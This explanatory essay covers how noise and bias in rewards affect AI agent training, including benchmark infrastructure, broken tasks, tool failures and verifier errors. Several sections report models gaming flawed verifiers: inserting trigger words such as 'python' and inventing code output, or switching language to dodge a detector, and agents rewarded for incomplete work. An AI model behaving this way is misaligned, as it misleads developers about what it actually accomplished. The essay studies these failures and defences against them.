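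Whether a variable is exogenous, meaning unaffected by the agent, can depend on the scale of the agent's actions. Maran and colleagues treat share prices as exogenous because their trader is small, and note that if a trader does move prices, the reward can sometimes include that effect. They also treat the net inflow of water into a reservoir as exogenous. They acknowledge that evaporation depends on the water's surface area, and so on how much water the operator has released, unless the walls are roughly vertical and evaporation is negligible.

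Correcting a reward for a supposed circumstance that the agent actually causes can make training worse than leaving the reward uncorrected. For example, an agent might send payment requests in rapid bursts, which adds 0.1 to its reward by saving time but raises the chance of an error from 10% to 40%. If each error subtracts 1.0, bursts lower the average reward by 0.2, so the uncorrected reward discourages them. If the shop blames the provider for errors and adds 1.0 back after each one, bursts instead raise the average reward by 0.1, and the agent learns to overload the payment system.

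## Task difficulty, tools and equipment in outcome rewards

Outcome rewards resemble the sales figures and production counts that employers use to judge staff. These counts can be exact and still mislead about the person who produced them, even though they look more objective than a supervisor's rating because they don't rest on opinion.

### Opportunity bias and situational constraints

Suppose one machinist has a new press that can stamp 60 parts an hour, and another has an old press that can stamp 40. The first works at 80% of the press's capacity and the second at 95%. The first makes 48 parts an hour and the second makes 38, so the less effective worker appears to be ahead by about a quarter. Psychologists call this opportunity bias, because the workers have unequal opportunities to produce.

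In 1980, Peters and O'Connor proposed a general account of situational constraints, the conditions that limit what people can achieve at work. They described eight kinds, according to *Organizational constraints and performance*. In a later questionnaire, which QIC-WD's *Organizational Constraints* summarizes, employees report how often each of 11 constraints makes their job difficult or impossible. These include poor equipment, missing equipment, lack of information and interruptions by other people.

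Constraints can lower people's results and also hide differences between them. If two machinists have presses that jam at 30 parts an hour, both produce 30, even if one is more skilled. *Situational constraints on the achievement* (2001) studied a service business over six periods, three of which had sales promotions that removed constraints on performance. Average performance was generally higher in those three periods, and performance also varied more. The promotions may also have motivated staff, so removing constraints may not explain the whole increase.

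Across many studies, organizational constraints and job performance are only weakly correlated. *Organizational constraints and performance* cites an average correlation of −0.07 over 17 samples with 8,764 people, and of −0.16 in five samples where employees rated themselves. A correlation of −0.07 accounts for about 0.5% of the variance. *Explaining the surprisingly weak relationship between organizational constraints and job performance* found evidence for two explanations: raters take constraints into account when they judge performance, and constraints both challenge and hinder people, effects that tend to cancel.

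If raters do make this allowance, a supervisor's rating may be fairer to an employee with a broken machine than a production count would be. That is one argument against treating records as inherently more accurate than ratings. But raters can allow too much or too little, particularly if they don't know the machine. A verifier normally makes no allowance, which is why the refund agent scored 0 for completion during the payment outage.

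### Memory limits in a coding benchmark

A coding agent's equipment is the computer on which it runs commands, usually a container, which is an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve through a command line, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the resources specified for its task, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

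Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specified amounts to no limit. It used the same Claude model, tasks and harness (the software that connects a model to the computer) each time.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Specified amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specified amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
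| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Preventing crashes explains only part of the 6-point rise in success, even though errors fell by 5.3 points overall. Between the strict limit and the threefold limit, errors fell by 3.7 points with little effect on success, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond the threefold limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so more than half of that later gain must have another source. Anthropic attributes it to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large software packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

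In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models first install the standard data-science packages. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory, so the limit helps determine which approach succeeds.

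Anthropic measured the test scores of a finished model, so the study doesn't show how memory limits affect training. But it gives a reason to expect that they do more than add noise. An agent trained on this task under the tight limit would get no reward for installing the packages and could learn to write the mathematics itself, while an agent trained with unlimited memory might learn to install the packages. The 6-point gap doesn't measure how strong this effect would be, because it averages over all the tasks and the approaches the model already preferred.

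The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. Anthropic repeated the comparison on 227 problems from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, with ten attempts at each. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, as expected, since these tasks need less memory. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its servers were slower at busy times, but did not measure this effect.

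Benchmark designers have since changed some of the tasks and limits. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench changed 28 tasks, according to its release notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Pass rates rose most on tasks that agents had failed because of outdated components, unsuitable resource limits or faulty specifications. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits the writer of Anthropic's study with the method for setting a later version's limits.

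### Differences between identical runs

Scores vary even when the equipment stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench problems. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem.

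The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The model Qwen3-32B, for example, solved 21.4% of the problems in one run and 26.4% in another with the same harness and temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise if it is based on single runs. Some evaluators now repeat their tests; Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, for instance, specifies three attempts per task.

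The runs differed even at a temperature of 0, which should remove the randomness because the model always picks the most probable next token. The way servers divide and group calculations causes small rounding differences, and one of these can be enough to change a token. Two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

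Much of this variation therefore comes from the agent's conduct, unlike the effect of a payment outage. Training depends on such variation, because an algorithm can only learn which actions work better if attempts differ. The experiment did not separate the agent's own choices from random events in the environment, such as a slow tool, so the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not an estimate of luck.

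A benchmark score averaged over 500 problems doesn't show how noisy a training reward is, because group-relative training may compare only eight attempts at one task. If the agent solves that task half the time, the success rate in a group of eight has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points.

The model DeepSWE-preview, in the harness used for its training, solved 34.4% of problems on average. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% of problems at least once and 15.5% every time, so 37.4% had both successes and failures. Group-relative training compares the rewards of attempts at the same problem. With a reward of 0 or 1, the remaining 62.6% would provide no training signal because all five attempts would receive the same reward.

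### Task difficulty in tests and in training

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between tasks. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a long-established measure of reliability:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

The researchers had most of their agents answer each question 64 times with the same prompt, and another language model checked the answers. The coefficient ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require agents to combine information from several documents. The lowest value, 0.30, came from GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, of which it answered 6.6% correctly. About 70% of the variance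 in those results was therefore between repeated attempts at the same question. This variance includes the effects of the model's random choices and of tool faults. It also includes the effect of slow responses, because the researchers counted any attempt longer than 120 seconds as wrong.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) depends on both the agent and the set of tasks, so it can change as the agent learns. Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also rises, but someone following this rule could reject real progress. Suppose an agent always solves the easy half of a benchmark and never the hard half. Its accuracy is 50% and its ICC is 1. If it learns to solve the hard tasks half the time, its accuracy rises to 75% but its ICC falls to 0.33.

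Group-relative training compares attempts at the same task, so an easy task gives no attempt an advantage over the others, but difficulty still affects how much the agent learns. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and must produce an itinerary that meets every requirement. In separate runs, they trained a three-billion-parameter model on 1,000 requests that were all easy, all medium, all hard or a mixture, keeping the starting model, reward scheme and number of updates the same. On a common test set, the model succeeded on 49.9% of requests after training on the mixture, 45.3% after the easy set, 41.1% after the medium set and 25.9% after the hard set.

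Wu and colleagues attribute the hard set's poor result to how few attempts succeeded. For a task with a 12% success rate, about the model's average on the test set before this training, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 64% of the time. At a 2% success rate, this falls to 15%. The reward scheme gave partial credit during most of the training, which should have reduced the problem, but the hard set still did much worse than the others.

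### Broken benchmark tasks

Some tasks look difficult because their designers made a mistake. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, where agents add features to existing software and automated tests check the results. A filter first checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of all 731) as broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The 445 tasks that passed the filter did not get this detailed review, so the audit could have missed some faults.

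OpenAI found four main kinds of fault. Some tests require implementation details that the instructions never mention. Some instructions omit requirements that an agent could not reasonably infer, and others point the agent towards the wrong behavior. These three faults can cause good work to fail. In the fourth kind, the tests check too little, so incomplete work can pass. Engineers chose this label most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

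The faults don't always stop a model from passing. The best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that fails only 19.7% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. It may benefit from lenient tests, guess an unstated requirement, or remember the original solution from its training data.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but it withdrew that recommendation after the audit. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained the earlier change. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Bjarnason and colleagues used the same benchmark for their 60,000 attempts. Repeated runs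 would not reveal such a fault, because an agent that fails an impossible task ten times out of ten looks consistent, and the ICC counts the fault as task difficulty.

Both audits cover tests of finished models, so they don't show how common these faults are in training tasks. Training tasks built from the same kinds of software records could contain the same faults, but the faults would affect learning in different ways. If every attempt at a broken task fails, group-relative training wastes computation without changing the policy. If an attempt passes only when it happens to use the function name that a hidden test expects, training rewards a lucky guess. Tests that check too little are more harmful, because an agent that regularly earns full reward for partial work may learn to stop early. Separately, graders can give wrong verdicts even when the task is sound.

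### How often tools fail

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged what their tools returned. Of 177,700 returns, 24,510 (13.8%) were errors, which the researchers sorted into eight kinds by their wording. The right-hand column below adds a judgment about whether the agent could be responsible, which the wording alone cannot show.

| Kind of error | Share | Could the agent have caused it? |
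|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable | 33.6% | Rarely |
| Login or permission refused | 17.9% | Sometimes, by attempting something it has no permission to do |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Sometimes, by asking for too much at once |
| Item not found | 10.5% | Often, by using a wrong or invented identifier |
| Invalid request | 10.2% | Usually |
| Other failure during execution | 8.3% | Unclear |
| Too many requests | 4.5% | Often, by sending requests too quickly |
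| Network connection failed | 0.3% | Rarely |

Only part of the 13.8% therefore reflects bad luck. Unavailable servers and failed connections make up about 34% of the errors, or nearly 5% of all tool returns. These shares are approximate because one error could count towards several kinds. The log comes from many tools and tasks with nothing held fixed, so it shows how common errors are but not how much they lower scores.

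Another benchmark, AgentNoiseBench, deliberately adds faults. Dong and colleagues report that when tools returned faulty, incomplete or misleading information, GPT-5.2's score on the benchmark's customer-service tasks fell from 81% to 61%, and Claude-4.5-Sonnet's fell from 73% to 57%. In the runs with added faults, attempts that went off course and then reached the right result by chance earned no credit, so stricter scoring may explain part of the decline. These are also test scores, and a model that handles faults badly in a test might learn to handle them if it encountered them in training.

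### Tool failures during training

Wu and colleagues tested how tool failures affect training. While training a three-billion-parameter model to plan trips, they randomly replaced some tool results with a message that the tool was unavailable. They varied the failure rate from 0% to 10% per call and kept the reward and all other settings the same. They then tested every version of the model without failures, so the scores reflected what each had learned in training. Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference. At 10%, training became slower and less stable, and the final success rate clearly fell.

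A failure rate of 10% per call affects most attempts, because planning a trip takes many calls. The successful examples the model first learned the task from averaged about nine. An attempt with nine calls has a 37% chance of at least one failure at the 5% rate and a 61% chance at the 10% rate.

Random failures add only noise if they subtract the same amount from every reward, but a missing flight can make a good plan fail as completely as a bad one. Suppose good plans succeed 60% of the time and bad plans 20%. If tool failures ruin 30% of attempts of either kind, the success rates fall to 42% and 14%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 28, so the average gradient becomes weaker as well as noisier. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation that failures left the model with too few successful attempts to learn from.

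The model may also have learned from frequent "tool unavailable" messages to retry or to manage without the tool, and neither habit helps when every tool works. Failures depended partly on conduct, because an agent that made more searches met more of them. Every version trained for the same number of passes through the data, so the experiment does not show whether failures slowed learning or changed what the model learned. Testing the models with failures switched on would have shown whether training at a 10% failure rate had any benefit. The experiment covered only one model size and one error message, and a larger model might tolerate more failures.

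Dong and colleagues deliberately introduced failures to teach an eight-billion-parameter model to recover from them. In each group of eight attempts, two ran with faulty tools and six with working ones. The trained model scored 38.4% on AgentNoiseBench's customer-service tasks with tool faults, compared with 20.8% for EnvScaler, an earlier method that started from the same model. This difference cannot be attributed to the faults alone, because they also trained the model on examples of successful recovery and gave it an additional learning signal. When they varied the proportion of faulty attempts, the results changed little.

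This arrangement leaves most attempts undisturbed, so successes remain more common than if every attempt faced the same faults. But it also compares attempts made with broken tools to those made with working ones. In the refund agent's table of completion rates, a careful agent succeeds 90% of the time with a working tool and 40% with a faulty one. If the agent is careful in all eight attempts and two have faulty tools, the group averages 77.5%. The two faulty-tool attempts average 37.5 points below that, although the agent was equally careful in all eight.

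## Errors made by automatic graders

A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts an incorrect result and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. The refund agent's completion check would produce a false positive if it counted any outgoing payment as a refund, including one for the wrong amount. It would produce a false negative if it searched one payment provider's log when the refund went through another.

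The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect results that a verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct results that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports such rates. Programs that compare an answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one such program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model that graded answers to MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Software tests tend to accept incorrect code because they try only a few inputs. By contrast, one reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

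### Random errors and the J formula

Suppose that a verifier's errors depend only on whether the result is correct. With a false-positive rate FP and a false-negative rate FN, a correct attempt earns 1 − FN on average and an incorrect attempt earns FP. The difference is

J = 1 − FP − FN

which statisticians call Youden's index. (It is unrelated to the rater effect J in the five-term sum.) If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average reward is FP + J × p. Subtracting this baseline leaves

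correct attempt: J × (1 − p)

incorrect attempt: −J × p

With an error-free verifier, an agent that succeeds with probability p gets a learning signal of 1 − p for a correct attempt and −p for an incorrect one. Verifier errors multiply both values, on average, by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. If those rates are 5% and 15%, J is 0.80. An agent that succeeds half the time then gets an average of +0.40 for a correct attempt and −0.40 for an incorrect one, instead of +0.50 and −0.50, so it learns in the same direction but more slowly.

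GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between correct and incorrect attempts then becomes J/σ. Grading errors also change σ. With the same two error rates, the gap is about 80% of its error-free size when the agent succeeds half the time, but only 57% when it succeeds 90% of the time, because false negatives add variation to groups whose rewards would otherwise be almost uniform.

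Rad and colleagues show that the sign of J determines the direction of training in their model. The success rate rises towards 1 if J is positive and falls towards 0 if J is negative. If J is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness and the policy drifts. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted verdicts, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J. In theory, then, random errors affect only the speed of learning if J is positive, but the delay can be long. Without false negatives, the remaining error rate eventually falls as 1/t², where t is training time. With false negatives, it falls as 1/t, so halving the remaining errors takes twice the training time instead of 1.4 times.

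In practice, training can fail well before the theoretical limit. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, runs by Rad and colleagues with J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when rewards had no errors. Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. In another study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4.

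### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that rewards decided by a coin toss raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4%. Such rewards should teach the agent nothing useful, because both error rates are 50% and J is 0. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewards for matching a wrong answer by 24.1.

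Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before this training, 65% of its answers included code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

They attribute this shift to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Common habits can therefore gain more than rare ones, even from random rewards. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked a useful habit of this kind, mostly gained little or got worse.

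Later studies dispute this explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the training and found that clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. Scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They argue that random rewards disrupt a model less when most of its attempts are already correct, so stronger models are more likely to gain. They support this with gains in a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to test problems that had leaked into the training data. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of this work, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Chen and colleagues'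 Llama result doesn't rule out leakage, because they say the models behind their Llama version had also seen MATH-500.

The effect also depends on the task and the starting model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of a model changed by different amounts after training on identical attempts with random rewards. When the questions were strings of random tokens, the outcome depended strongly on whether they were accompanied by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. This suggests that random updates can strengthen useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out.

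The cause remains unsettled, but a higher score doesn't prove that the reward contained useful information. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that such gains may not reflect improvements in capability. Developers can check by training a second copy of the model on random rewards and testing both copies on problems newer than the model. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than correct ones changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

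### Errors that follow particular kinds of answer

The J formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that a verifier accepts every wrong answer of one kind and rejects all other wrong answers, and that this kind at first makes up 5% of the agent's wrong answers. If the verifier also rejects 15% of correct answers at random, J is still 0.80. But a wrong answer of the accepted kind always earns 1, while a correct answer earns 0.85 on average. The policy with the highest reward therefore gives only that kind of wrong answer, which raises the false-positive rate to 100% and lowers J to −0.15.

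In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such systematic errors. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums of decimal numbers, where a program could always determine the true answer. With an accurate verifier, the success rate rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added one fault at a time to the verifier.

| Fault in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
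| Reverses some verdicts at random | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the true value | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapse |

False negatives only delayed learning because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive words that confused the language detector. False positives did more lasting damage. The verifier that accepted nearby values soon accepted almost everything, which left group-relative training with no differences in reward to learn from.

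After the trigger word "Certainly", the models reasoned much as before, but after "python" they wrote code they could not run and made up its output. The two words therefore had different effects. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate verifier.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing a trigger would have had if graded accurately. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative, and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage became rarer and did little harm.

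A verifier's initial error rate therefore doesn't predict the result of training. In another test, the verifier accepted nearby wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first than the version that accepted both, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. When an accurate verifier was used on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse took an accurate verifier on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

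### Faulty test suites

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied faults that already existed in MBPP, rather than designing faults by hand as Egashira and colleagues did. MBPP is a widely used set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the problems. In one condition the model was rewarded for passing the original tests, and in the other for passing about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before collecting the data.

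The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but hardly affected what the model learned. Zhang scored the models on new problems with the larger kind of test suite, also used in the stricter training condition, which should if anything have favoured the model trained under that condition. That model did only 0.20 points better. The upper confidence limit was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

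Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that the weak tests had rewarded but that failed the stricter tests, and classed 47.57% as genuinely wrong. The share of these wrong programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without making them more common. Two other small models gave similar results, but larger models or longer training might not.

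Developers can also find weak test suites before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false reward each problem later gave. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the false reward.

### Simulators that report false successes

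Some agents practise in a simulator because real websites and tools are slow or costly to use. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping agent using a language model as the simulator. The model predicted both the next web page and whether the purchase met the customer's requirements. The researchers then took 9,216 rollouts from nine stages of training and replayed them in the real shopping program. The simulator had mislabelled 4.4% to 14.0% of the rollouts, depending on the stage.

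Most errors were false successes. In a run that used only the simulator, false successes rose from 37 per 1,024 rollouts after 30 updates to 131 after 75, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. In a household-task environment, however, false failures were more common.

The errors affected learning. The same partly trained agent reached a success rate of 60.0% when given 30 more updates with real rewards and 51.0% when those rewards were simulated, although it saw simulated pages in both cases. In another comparison, the success rate was 60.5% after correcting false successes in half the groups, 52.5% after correcting false failures, 55.0% after correcting both, and 45.0% after correcting neither. Correcting both may have scored lower than correcting only false successes by chance, because a success rate measured on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

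Checking every simulated result would defeat the purpose of the simulator, so Mao and colleagues checked only a quarter of the groups in each update. One wrong grade can alter the scores of a whole group, so they used a simple classifier to predict where a check would most change the comparison between attempts, and checked those groups. This led to a success rate of 62.0% on 500 tasks, compared with 58.2% when they checked the groups with the most likely errors and 55.0% when they chose groups at random.

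False rewards grew in this study but not in Zhang's, perhaps because the graders' faults differed. A weak test for one Python problem rewards a particular wrong program that is little use on other problems, but a simulator may make the same kind of mistake on many tasks, so an agent can benefit from it repeatedly.

### When a grader's error becomes the agent's conduct

A random grading error is a circumstance, because the agent cannot make a wrong answer more likely to pass. A systematic error can also start as a circumstance. An untrained agent may write "python" for reasons unrelated to the verifier and receive an undeserved reward. Once those rewards make the agent write "python" more often, the extra reward comes from its conduct, just as higher ratings do when an agent learns to flatter customers. Developers can look for this change by measuring the false-positive rate on the agent's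 own responses throughout training. The rate stays constant if the errors are random but rises if training is making the agent trigger a systematic error more often.

The change matters because some corrections assume that error rates stay fixed. The simplest replaces each reward R with (R − FP) / J, where FP is the false positive rate and J is 1 minus both error rates, so that correct attempts average 1 and incorrect ones average 0. With a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 15%, an accepted attempt gets 1.19 and a rejected one gets −0.06. But an incorrect response that the verifier always accepts also gets 1.19, so the correction doesn't discourage it. Gupta and Joshi found no test of such methods against false positives that an agent could learn to trigger.

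### Correct answers from bad reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer can grade every answer correctly and still reward poor work. If the developer also wants sound reasoning, the reward omits part of the ultimate criterion. This omission is called deficiency, and a more accurate answer key doesn't remove it. Gupta and Joshi point out that rewarding a correct answer reached through poor reasoning is a false positive if the intended reward includes valid reasoning. On a question with four options, for example, a guess is right 25% of the time, so even a perfect answer key has a 25% false-positive rate as a test of whether the agent reasoned or guessed.

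Some shortcuts succeed far more often than guesses. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) trained models on two problems that each have a single best solution: scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Scores rose, but often because training strengthened superficial rules of thumb instead of teaching new reasoning strategies.

Outcome rewards don't always lower reasoning quality. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning quality fell on some tasks but rose on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Accuracy on that level rose from 0.11 to 0.56, and two measures of reasoning quality rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and from 0.23 to 0.42. Hard problems may have fewer shortcuts to the right answer, so that an agent has to reason better to earn more reward.

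### What training data cannot reveal, and how audits help

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that developers cannot, in general, find accepted errors by studying the training records. For example, two shops might have the same agent, customers and verifier. In one, every refund that the verifier accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The verdicts are the same in both shops, so the agent's responses, rewards and updates follow the same probabilities. Any alarm based on these records is therefore equally likely to go off in both shops.

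Even when some accepted responses are known to be wrong, the records alone cannot show which ones, because they are equally compatible with different accepted responses being wrong. So no method that uses only the records is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses. The proof holds even if the records include every parameter and gradient, as long as they include no outside information about correctness. A supervisor who knows the refund policy and reads the conversations adds such information.

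Moya and colleagues also derive when accepted errors grow as a share of all accepted responses. For each group of responses, let s be the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Then the share q grows if

(s_error − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + q × |s_error − s_correct|² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. In a simple simulation, correctness rose when errors initially made up 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell throughout when they made up 50%.

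Their remedy uses audits, in which someone determines whether an accepted response is truly correct. It has three steps:

1. From the audited errors, calculate the parameter change that would make them more likely.
2. Remove the part of this change that would affect the verifier's overall acceptance rate.
3. Subtract a multiple of the remainder from the normal training update.

The second step protects correct responses. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the accepted responses are all the correct ones plus any errors it lets through. The correction doesn't change the total of accepted responses, so any reduction in accepted errors produces an equal increase in correct responses. The correction still has to be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pressure towards errors.

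Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model that replaced digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which those digits were right but the earlier ones were wrong. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

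The mathematical guarantee requires audits to cover every accepted error the policy produces, and it assumes exact gradients and no false negatives. Partial audits also worked in the experiment, but the conditions were favourable. Copying the hint was an easy error to find, and the researchers had deliberately made accepted errors common before training began. An audit of a quarter of the responses would include many examples of a common error, but it could miss a rare error until training had made it common.

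## Differences between raters, human and machine

No program can check whether an explanation is clear or an apology sounds sincere, so developers ask people or other AI models to rate such qualities. The rating depends partly on who gives it. Suppose the refund shop has reviewers read conversations and score the agent from 1 to 5 on accuracy, tone and clarity. If one reviewer averages 3.1 and another 4.2 on the same conversations, they differ in severity. A reviewer who likes a friendly opening may also give a higher score for accuracy, which is called halo. Another may dislike exclamation marks. Psychologists use the term "idiosyncratic rater effects" for everything in a rating that is peculiar to one rater, including severity, halo and tastes.

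Complaints about halo go back at least to 1920. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues describe how the psychologist Edward Thorndike studied an organization's rating system and found that raters could not judge different aspects of a person's work independently.

### How closely supervisors agree

Interrater reliability is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same people. If the raters are interchangeable and their errors are unrelated, this correlation equals the share of variance in either rater's scores that comes from what they both measure. It is not squared, because both scores are imperfect measures of the same thing. For many years the standard figure for supervisors was 0.52, from a 1996 meta-analysis of 40 studies, which was usually taken to mean that nearly half the variance in a supervisor's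 ratings was error.

Newer estimates are higher. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found an average of 0.65 across 132 samples, using a method that keeps a few very large studies from dominating the result. Reliability was 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees, so the paper advises against using one average for every job. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) also found 0.65, but from only 22 samples. It excluded studies that compared a direct supervisor's ratings with those of, for example, a more senior leader, who may see less of the employee's work. Reliability was 0.67 when supervisors gave ratings for research and 0.60 when organizations used the ratings in practice.

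Averaging over several raters helps. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

An employer needs four raters to reach a reliability of 0.80 if r is 0.52, and three if r is 0.65. This calculation assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated. If all the raters share a prejudice, they agree more, but averaging their ratings does not remove the prejudice.

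### Severity, personal views and random error

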